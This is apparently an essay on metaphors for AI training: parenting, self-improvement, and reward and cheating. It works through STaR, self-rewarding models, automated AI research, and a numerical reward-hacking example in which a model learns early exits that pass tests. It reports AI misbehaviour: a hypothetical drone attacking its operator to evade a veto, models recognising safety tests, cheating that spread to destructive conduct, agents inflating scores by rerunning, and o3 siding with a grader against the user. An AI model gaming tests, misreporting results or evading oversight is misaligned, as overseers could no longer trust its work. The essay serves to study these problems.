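Geoffrey Hinton, co-author of the 2015 distillation paper, casts AI as the parent and people as the child. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as quoted in Fortune (2025). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to another Fortune article (2025). He said people could not expect to dominate such systems and developers should give AI maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

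TechCentral.ie (2026) called Hinton's idea of AI as a mother sexist, though not necessarily in intent. A baby's cry controls its mother because evolution produced mothers who respond to it, but AI training starts with no inherited response. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he did not know how to produce one. His metaphor is a reasonable way to describe a goal, a powerful system that keeps caring about weaker beings, but it does not explain how to reach that goal.

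Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the energy used in AI training by describing human upbringing as training too. Brake, in *The Metaphor is the Message*, quotes his remark at a summit in India that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which Altman said takes twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Brake objects that Altman offered no figures, and that equal energy use would not make a model and a person equally valuable.

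A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy daily, or roughly 17,000 over twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues at Google estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, which is small by present standards, took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, some 75 times as much. A defender could answer that one model serves millions of people and that raising a child also takes energy for heating and transport. Those adjustments would be reasonable, but Altman gave no figures to support his comparison. It also treats the food a child eats as energy spent on producing a useful adult.

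### Shah's three stages

Chirag Shah, a professor of information and computer science at the University of Washington, argues for the comparison in a book. He worked on it for five years without knowing how it would end, then found the ending in his experience as a parent, according to *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026), published by the university's Information School. When his children were in kindergarten, he could control nearly everything in their lives, but he knew that wouldn't last.

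*Raising AI* (Shah, 2026) argues for giving AI autonomy in stages, the method parents already use to raise capable beings whose values nobody can program directly. The stages are Conformity (strict rules while abilities are narrow), Consultation (explanation and negotiation as they broaden) and Collaboration (partnership once the child or AI surpasses those raising it in some areas). Shah maps them onto the path from narrow to general AI and adds a nine-year plan. He opposes relying on regulation and guardrails to contain AI, which he thinks is like containing a toddler and works only until the toddler learns to walk. He also opposes releasing AI widely so that many people can find its flaws, because such scrutiny "doesn't install values".

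He denies that AI is a child, is conscious, or is owed rights: "I'm borrowing the method, not the sentiment." Few users of the metaphor are so explicit about which conclusions they want readers to draw. He considers parenting the most demanding form of oversight people have ever run, so he does not think the method is soft.

The denial clarifies what Shah means, but not whether the method works on something other than a child. The method's long record comes from raising humans, who generally care what their parents think and rarely become much more capable than they are. Granting authority in steps is also used outside families, such as with learner drivers and junior doctors, whose examiners have written criteria for moving them up. This part of the proposal is sound without the metaphor.

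Anyone who describes training as raising a child needs a way to tell when a system has earned more freedom. Anthropic promises in its constitution to "give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi finds this line of thinking worrying because future systems that do not deserve autonomy will be able to convince people that they do. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. Teenagers also behave better when they are being watched, but their parents can judge them by years of behaviour when they were off guard.

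Shah's example of guardrails failing is a military drone in a US simulation, "or a thought experiment depending on whose version you believe". The drone had a target, but a human operator could veto the strike, so the drone attacked the operator. When the team deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The story was a thought experiment from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. After newspapers reported it, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

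A thought experiment can make a good point, and the point of this one concerns the scoring. Suppose that a destroyed target is worth 10 points and that the operator has just vetoed a strike. With made-up numbers, the drone's choices look like this:

| Scoring rule | Obey the veto | Kill the operator, then strike | Destroy the tower, then strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for a destroyed target | 0 | 10 | 10 |
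| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 0 | −40 | 10 |
| 10 points only for a target the operator approved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, the veto doesn't affect the score, so the drone gains points by ignoring it. The team in the story penalized one way around the veto but not another. Under the third rule, the drone gains nothing by evading the veto, and over many missions it would lose the points for strikes that the operator would have approved. But it could still gain points by tricking the operator into approving a strike. Shah is therefore right that blocking one loophole at a time is a poor strategy. However, the story is about a badly specified points scheme, and it gives no reason to think that explanation or partnership would have worked better on the same drone.

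### How a model differs from a child

Babies are born with hunger, fear, attachment and curiosity, and parents work with these drives. A model starts training as random numbers, with no drives, so anything like a drive in the finished model comes from the training text or from later stages of training. A developer can't count on inborn curiosity or a wish to please to help with the training.

Curiosity matters because it lets children choose their own data. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that young children learn somewhat as scientists do, by acting on things to find out what causes what. A toddler may drop a spoon five times to see what happens, without being told to. In pretraining, by contrast, the program supplies the next batch of text regardless of what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning is closer to how children learn because the model learns from its own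 attempts, but developers still choose the tasks and the verifier.

In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers boil a stone and persuade villagers to add everything that gives the soup its taste. The tale suits pretraining, where the ingredients are other people's writing. But it offers little insight into how capable models can become, and they now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

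The pace of growth is a bigger problem for Shah's stages. A child's strength, knowledge and judgement grow over many years, and parents can watch this happen. A model gains much of its ability in weeks, before most of its training on how to behave. After release, its weights don't change unless someone trains it again, and the next version may come from a new run that starts from random weights. There is still some continuity between versions. Askell points out that new models learn about earlier Claudes from text, and Zvi expects the constitution to spread into other companies' training data too.

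Developers can also save a model, train it in two different ways from the same starting point and discard the worse result. Turing's proposal depended on this kind of experiment, which parents cannot run. However, every copy of a model shares the same faults. Amodei warns that while people vary enormously, AI systems across the industry are trained in similar ways and may be built on only a few base models, so their failures may coincide.

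Unlike a child, a model never reaches an age at which it becomes answerable for its own actions and its maker's responsibility ends. Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending, would declare AI systems non-sentient and hold only the people who build or use them liable for harm. Its sponsor wanted to rule out the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

Parental language can make a developer look less responsible than it is. Anthropic admits in its constitution that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and it accepts full responsibility for its own actions. Zvi responds that most human children also arrive in less than ideal circumstances, and that one does the best one reasonably can by them. This comparison is too kind to the company, because it can delay a release, while parents cannot postpone a child who has already been born.

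### Outgrowing faults

A person who thinks of a model as young may see deception in a test as a phase, since most small children stop hitting and lying. This is a mistake for a model already in use, because it does not mature between training runs. A later version may well behave better, but only if engineers find the fault and change the training in a way that removes it.

The metaphor can also make people more careful. Parents know that a child who keeps the rules at home may behave differently elsewhere, and that children pick up lessons nobody meant to teach. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to behave destructively in other ways, which Amodei explains by saying that Claude decided it must be a "bad person". In procedural terms, updates that made cheating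 more likely also made other misconduct more likely. An engineer who thought of each task as a separate score would have had little reason to look for this effect, which a parent might have worried about immediately.

Amodei also uses upbringing to warn that a powerful AI could turn out like the few people who do terrible things despite being raised not to harm others. Askell told Favreau about trying to teach a child to be good and then wondering "what do they do when they're like 15?" Amodei and Askell were already working on AI safety when they made the comparison, so their examples can't show that it made them more careful. A reader who sees only the phrase "raising AI" may picture a toddler rather than a teenager or an adult who does harm.

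## Training described as self-improvement

Describing training as teaching or raising a model implies that someone else is involved, but "the model taught itself" mentions only the model, so a reader may conclude that nobody else chose the lessons or checked the answers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement, traces the idea of a self-improving machine to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. People who build AI now use similar words for a program that plays games against itself, a model trained on its own filtered answers, a model that grades its own output, and AI agents that do research on the next model.

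### Playing against itself

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, comes closest to earning the phrase. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) wrote that it "becomes its own teacher". Its network started from random weights and saw no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better because they take later moves into account. The program plays both sides with these until the game ends, and the rules of Go determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the update then lowers

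loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln(pₐ)

The first part pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second has the same form as the distillation loss, with the search as teacher and the network as student. Since the search uses that same network, "its own teacher" is a fair summary of the formula. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

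DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the scoring method, the search algorithm, the network design and the computers. They told the program that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original, and they decided when to stop. The rules matter most when comparing this with other kinds of training, because they determine without error who won each game. No similar check exists for a legal brief or a medical answer, so a reader who hears that a program taught itself Go shouldn't infer that it could teach itself medicine in the same way.

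### Training on filtered answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the metaphor to name their method STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". The method starts with a language model, a set of questions with an answer key, and a few worked examples that people wrote. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the attempts that match. When an answer is wrong, the model receives the correct one as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat the process with the new version until the scores stop rising.

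A model with 6 billion weights trained this way reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60% when fine-tuned on the answers alone. The model produced the reasoning, but people produced the questions and the answer key, which can be used to check only the final answer. With five options per question, a blind guess is right one time in five, and the faulty reasoning behind it then goes into the training set.

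A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at some hard problems and 200 are correct. The verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the 800 wrong ones, which is 40. It has judged 96% of the attempts correctly, which sounds good. But the next round trains on 240 examples, and 40 of them, about 17%, are wrong. In general, if a is the share of attempts that are correct and e the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts,

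share of kept examples that are wrong = e(1 − a) / (a + e(1 − a))

With the same verifier, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when the model gets half the problems right, and 49% are wrong when it gets one in twenty right. The training data is therefore worst on the problems the model can barely do, where developers most want it to improve.

Whether wrong answers persist over repeated rounds of training depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. Suppose, for simplicity, that each new version of the model produces right and wrong answers in exactly the proportions it was trained on. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a wrong answer it accepted once will probably fail the next time, but if it always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind remains after every round.

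| | Random mistakes | One kind of wrong answer always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, round 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong among kept examples, round 1 | 17% | 17% |
| Correct attempts, round 2 | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong among kept examples, round 2 | 1% | 17% |
| Correct attempts, round 3 | 99% | 83% |
| Attempts the verifier accepts, round 3 | 99% | 100% |

So a loop with a flawed verifier can still produce a much better model, and random mistakes largely wash out. In the right-hand column, however, progress stops at 83% while the verifier reports a perfect score, and more rounds won't help. (If the accepted wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, reinforcement learning can make things worse, which is how reward hacking starts.)

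The phrase "the model improved itself" leaves out the verifier, which is where the error entered. The model wrote the 40 bad examples, but it also wrote 760 other wrong answers that did no harm because the verifier rejected them. An engineer who wants to fix the problem should look at the answer key or the tests, but the word "self" draws attention to the model.

### Models that grade their own output

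In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model itself as the verifier. They first fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on about 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,600 examples of grading. A separate, fixed model generated new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5 using the researchers' rubric. Preference tuning then shifted it towards its highest-scoring answer and away from its lowest. The researchers ran the cycle twice, using the updated model as both writer and judge the second time.

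GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before the first cycle and 20.4% of the time after the second. The answers also more than doubled in length. The researchers noted that such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was real improvement.

The "self" is more literal here than in STaR, so the error is harder to catch. A model that has learned a false statement will probably write it and then approve it, the case in the right-hand column of the table. People who mark their own work have the same problem, so the ordinary meaning of "self-improvement" suggests the right worry here. Even in this method, people supplied the rubric and the first examples and chose the number of rounds.

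### Claims and methods

Recent papers and company posts often describe training as self-teaching even when it involves considerable outside help. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calls the training of its R1-Zero model "self-evolution". The phrase conveys that the model improved without human examples of reasoning, which was new. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to the method section, programs determined the reward by comparing final answers with known ones or running code against tests, and the model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning in the required format. People had collected the problems and the answers.

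*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with "zero data" in its subtitle. The model invents its own programming puzzles and solves them, and the software that runs Python code checks both the puzzles and the solutions. The researchers chose three types of puzzle and wrote a reward that favours puzzles the model solves only some of the time. But the model had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human text. "Zero data" means that this last stage used no human-made problem sets, and a reader who knows only the title could easily think the model started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did.

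*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization as a method in which "the AI teaches itself based on its previous mistakes". The model makes an attempt, and a verifier returns feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. With this feedback added to its input, the same model recalculates the probability of each token in the attempt. Training then moves the probabilities it assigns without the feedback towards the recalculated ones. The model does act as its own teacher, but it is a better teacher only because it has the feedback, which comes from outside the model.

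The gap between headline and text is bigger in writing about AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is about the company delegating more of its development work to AI systems. The company writes "We are not there yet" about a system that could design and develop its own successor. Fortune (2026) reported the post as a warning that AI may soon improve itself "without meaningful human involvement", and gave the supporting figure that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that the company was claiming "early signs" of AI "building itself". The research agenda Axios was describing referred to AI "contributing to speeding up" research and development, which is a weaker claim than AI building itself.

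Some readers took the company's framing for advertising. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the framing along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both explanations can be true, and neither affects whether the phrase is accurate.

### AI agents as researchers

"Self-improvement" is becoming a more accurate description of training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Human direction evidently makes a difference. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by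 November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. The company still described humans as "central to AI development".

Research involves choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data and training models to resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and designs the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare the computing time that the model and the best human expert on that task needed to reach the same score. They recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

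Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. This measure of efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

People supplied the research problem, the data, the scoring code and a limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took them 30 hours to design and build. On four tasks, they withheld the scoring code and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. In almost every run, the models built a substitute test. This is closer to self-improvement than anything in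 STaR, because the model constructs part of the verifier.

The models produced no new kinds of method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and none contained a structural component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, and 72% of the experts' work combined published components.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. For all ten faults, the best method improved the model on a test the agents had never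 seen. The agents also beat experienced human researchers' ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted any, though the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results.

Surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did only about as well as agents that chose their own direction. People still chose the ten faults, the tests, the models to train, the rules and the time limit, and they inspected the tests by hand before accepting them.

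In most of these runs, the agent and the model it trained were different models, so "self" fits poorly. However, 74% of the methods used text that the small model being trained had generated. Chen and colleagues came closer to literal self-improvement in a last experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full training. People at the company had already given the early version some training of this kind.

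The verifier matters here too. Anthropic wrote in its account of the project that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix reports that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check for lost ability because its 200 questions were too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

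Selecting the best of several runs can also introduce random error. Agents in this project sometimes retrained an almost identical model to try for a higher score by chance, which accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating. Owen and Bye found the same behaviour in a harder test, in which they gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which neither had seen. The better of the two achieved 15% of that method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and both reported results inflated by repeated runs. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper did better but still fell short. Matching a published invention evidently requires more than tuning a method efficiently within a given task.

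Models also still struggle to choose what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that came out later, and found that the models matched the broad directions of human research but were far behind on concrete approaches. Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgement, since a brilliant proposal might look odd to most of them. Researchers also disagree with each other: Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

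If people hand over more of this work, their review becomes the verifier in a much larger loop. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The calculation above shows one way this could happen. Reviewers who regularly miss a certain kind of mistake would accept it in every generation, and each generation would help build the next.

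Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is quoted at length in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes legislation with a "speed limit". Amodei defines recursive self-improvement as using AI models to improve the next generation and calls it "a broad spectrum of activities". The spectrum starts with routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have given to models for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He proposes that companies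 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait.

Lifland estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that applying such a rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports the rule but wants a longer wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short.

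The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) refers to "AI improving itself". Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, has the company rather than the AI as its subject, and says that for 14 days "we will not apply that model" to research on its successor. This waiting period makes sense only if people still decide when to use a model for that research.

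## Reward, incentive and cheating as words for reward hacking

Most of the words engineers use for reward hacking come from dealings between people, as when they say that a model has an incentive, cheats, games the test or wants the reward. "Reward" is the hardest of these to avoid because it is also the technical name for a number used in the training update. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person receives and usually enjoys, and an incentive is a reward the person knows about beforehand. The technical definition doesn't require the model to receive the number, enjoy it or know about it beforehand. Trained models might still come to act as though they were seeking it, and researchers argued about this for years with very little data, until some became available in 2026.

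### What the reward does to the weights

The basic method of reinforcement learning for language models is the policy gradient. After an attempt, the training program applies this rule:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the attempt becomes more likely, and the reward scales the move. A reward of 0 means no move at all. (In practice, developers usually subtract the average score of similar attempts first, so that below-average attempts become less likely.)

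A model with a single adjustable number can illustrate reward hacking. Suppose its task is to repair a faulty program and it has only two options. It can make the program exit early, as `sys.exit(0)` does, which always passes the tests, or it can attempt a repair, which passes 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The adjustable number θ is the log-odds of the early exit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model chooses the early exit. At the start p is 10%, so θ is about −2.2.

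Raising θ slightly increases ln(p) at a rate of 1 − p and decreases ln(1 − p) at a rate of p. Early exits therefore push θ up, and successful repairs push it down. The exact gradient is the average push over everything the model might do:

p × 1 × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.4 × p = 0.6 × p × (1 − p)

With a step size of 10, the first update adds 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 to θ, which raises the probability of the early exit from 10% to 16%. Later updates work the same way.

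| Updates | Early exits | Attempts that pass | Programs really repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 46% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 30% | 58% | 28% |
| 3 | 60% | 76% | 16% |
| 4 | 86% | 92% | 5% |

No term in the rule represents cheating or wanting. A genuine repair that passes gets the same reward as an early exit, and the early exit becomes more common only because it passes more often. If repairs passed 90% of the time, the same four updates would raise the early exit from 10% of attempts to only 14%, so a model that was better at repairs would hack less without being any more honest. The starting rate matters too, since an early exit that began at one attempt in a thousand would still be at about one in a thousand after four updates.

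Similar arithmetic works for full-sized models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation in which a behaviour's gain per batch equals a constant times the share of attempts that show it times its average advantage in reward. In the example, the constant is 10, the share is 0.1 and the advantage is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, so the gain is again 0.54. (Beam's training method also divides the advantage by the spread of scores among attempts at the same prompt.) The model's developers found that its behaviour after fine-tuning helped predict its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. They predicted these changes better when they also accounted for how well each behaviour scored.

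The table also shows that early exits increase faster as they become more common. They gain 6 percentage points in the first update and 30 in the third, because a more common behaviour receives more of the reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same feedback for three widely used training methods and concludes that all three amplify whatever strategy the model already uses most. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this feedback "rich-get-richer", a phrase about money that fits the mathematics well.

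### One hack, four descriptions

Each metaphor for training gives a different picture of the model after its fourth update. In one, the model is a student who hands in blank pages after noticing that the examiner never reads the answers. In another, it is a child with a bad habit that nobody corrected in time. In a third, it is a system that doubled its own pass rate in four rounds without any human examples. An engineer who avoids all three might say only that the test program records an early exit as a pass.

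| Description | What an engineer would inspect first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A cheating student | The model's written reasoning, for signs that it recognised the trick | The update requires no recognition: one adjustable number was enough |
| A misbehaving child | Its behaviour on other tasks, and the examples it trained on earlier | It will not outgrow the habit, and more training on the same tests strengthens it |
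| A system improving itself | The pass rate, which rose from 46% to 92% | Real repairs fell from 36% to 5%, and people wrote the tests |
| A faulty test | How the test program records a program that exits early | The model keeps the habit after someone corrects the test |

The middle column is a guess based on the ordinary meaning of the words, and it doesn't show whether engineers follow them. The faulty test is the best place to start, since the other three descriptions can all lead an engineer away from the line of code that caused the problem. But correcting the test doesn't by itself remove the habit the model has learned. Without further training, the model still exits early 86% of the time. If the engineer corrects the test so that an early exit scores 0 and resumes training with the same step size, it takes six updates to bring the habit back below 10%, compared with the four it took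 to form.

The table includes the comparison to a child because bad behavior may spread from one task to others. Amodei describes a model that behaved destructively in other ways after it had cheated, which is a reason to look at other tasks that neither the pass rate nor the test program would give.

"Cheating" suggests that the remedy is to catch the model and punish it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use the word in their first sentence but reject this remedy. Developers can add a monitor that flags hacks and lowers their reward, but the hacks it misses keep their full reward, so training can move the model towards those. The metaphor is a good warning here, because pupils who are punished for cheating can learn not to get caught.

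Hu and Ward's team propose an alternative that has no equivalent in a school. When the monitor flags a hack, the training program confines the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which the developers remove when training ends. In their experiments, removing those weights prevented hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. Thinking about where an update goes seems much more likely to lead to this method than thinking about dishonest pupils.

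### Turner's objection to "reward"

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that the word "reward" had misled people about what reinforcement learning produces. Many writers on AI risk expected a very capable system to pursue its own reward, and so to seize whatever produced it. Turner called a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He thought training would probably not produce one.

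A trainer might teach a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations concern rubbish and bins, because that is what the robot's network was processing at the time. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason to expect it to try to press the button itself, since no earlier update strengthened a decision that it had made in order to get the button pressed. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

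Turner illustrates the point by replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", since few people would assume that a machine wants its cognition updated. This is McDermott's renaming trick, but the new term is not quite as neutral here, because "cognition" is a large word for what may be one log-odds value, and Turner's favourite verb for the process, "chisel", is a metaphor. Turner admits to the "potential treacheries of anglicizing imaginary gradient updates". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, builds on this vocabulary to propose that researchers describe models in terms of computations that influence their actions and that training makes more or less influential. He argues that language closer to the training process may lead to better predictions.

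Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that chiefly aim at it. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. Certain learning methods have been mathematically proven to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

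Other researchers who shared this view preferred to talk about selection throughout. On this account, policy-gradient training is more like breeding dogs than teaching them with biscuits. A dog that sits for a biscuit has tasted biscuits before and expects another, but a breeder can get obedient puppies without biscuits by keeping only the dogs that sit. The model starts each attempt with no memory of the last one, acts, and stops. The training program then changes the weights, and the reward never appears in the model's input.

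Describing training as selection helps explain an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the program ran to the right anyway. This is hard to explain if the program wanted the coin, but unsurprising if training selected for any behaviour that reached the coin, since running to the right had always done so.

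People who describe training as selection also warn against taking the comparison too literally. A breeder chooses among many animals, whereas training usually changes one network in small steps. A network that would score very well may never appear, because every route to it from the present one passes through networks that score badly. So the fact that a network would score well doesn't mean training will produce it. Some people also defend the comparison between reward and a dog's biscuit. The biscuit goes into the dog's stomach and never reaches the brain, which changes because of signals that follow the taste. In that respect the dog's brain is like the network, which doesn't receive the reward either.

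### Two replies

One reply to Turner is that the argument covers a narrow class of systems. Turner partly accepted this in 2023, adding a note that limits the essay to policy-gradient methods where the system has no model of its surroundings to plan with. AlphaGo Zero falls outside that limit because it plans by search. "It looks for moves that lead to a win" describes a step the program carries out, and the reward measured wins. Other methods give the model a desired score as part of its input, so the model literally receives a reward figure.

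Although language models are mostly trained by policy gradients, their pretraining matters more here, because it exposes them to a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's robot had no thoughts about the button for an update to strengthen, whereas a language model may have such thoughts on its first attempt. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since withdrawn the part of the argument that depended on the system learning about reward too late. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

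The other reply is that few researchers had made the mistake. One commenter under the essay agreed with it "at some level" but pointed out that alignment researchers at AI laboratories were already discussing how far gradient descent falls short of the optimum. Turner had collected quotations in an appendix to show otherwise, including a standard textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That definition can be read as describing the algorithm's purpose, which is compatible with Turner's view of what the algorithm produces. An expert's admission in the same appendix is better evidence: "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it." This expert reports having been misled, at least partly by the word "reward", but one case doesn't show how many others were.

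### Hacking without seeking

As more examples of reward hacking appeared, people asked Turner whether the examples refuted the essay. He replied that "reward hacking" has had two meanings since researchers first defined it in 2016. A system may find an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into the program. Or it may try to raise the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Nearly all the known cases are of the first kind, and the essay was about the second.

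The one-number model supports his view. It hacks in 86% of its attempts, but it has nowhere to store a fact about a reward, let alone a desire for one.

A large model's written reasoning often mentions scoring, so reading it may help show whether the model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model explicitly sets the request aside to satisfy the grader.

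Such a passage is suggestive, but a sentence about reward can be shorthand for doing well, or an echo of pretraining text about AI. It can also spread through training without causing anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small simulated model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the experimenters varied how closely an unrelated trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. A trait that was absent from every output at the start could not change.

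The early-exit example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 80% of early exits and 10% of repairs come with a remark about what the tests check. The share of all attempts containing such a remark then rises from 17% at the start to 70% after four updates. An engineer reading the transcripts would conclude that the model was becoming obsessed with its tests, but would be wrong if the remarks had no effect on which option the model took. Finding out requires changing the model's estimate of what the grader will accept and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

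### Changing what a model believes about its grader

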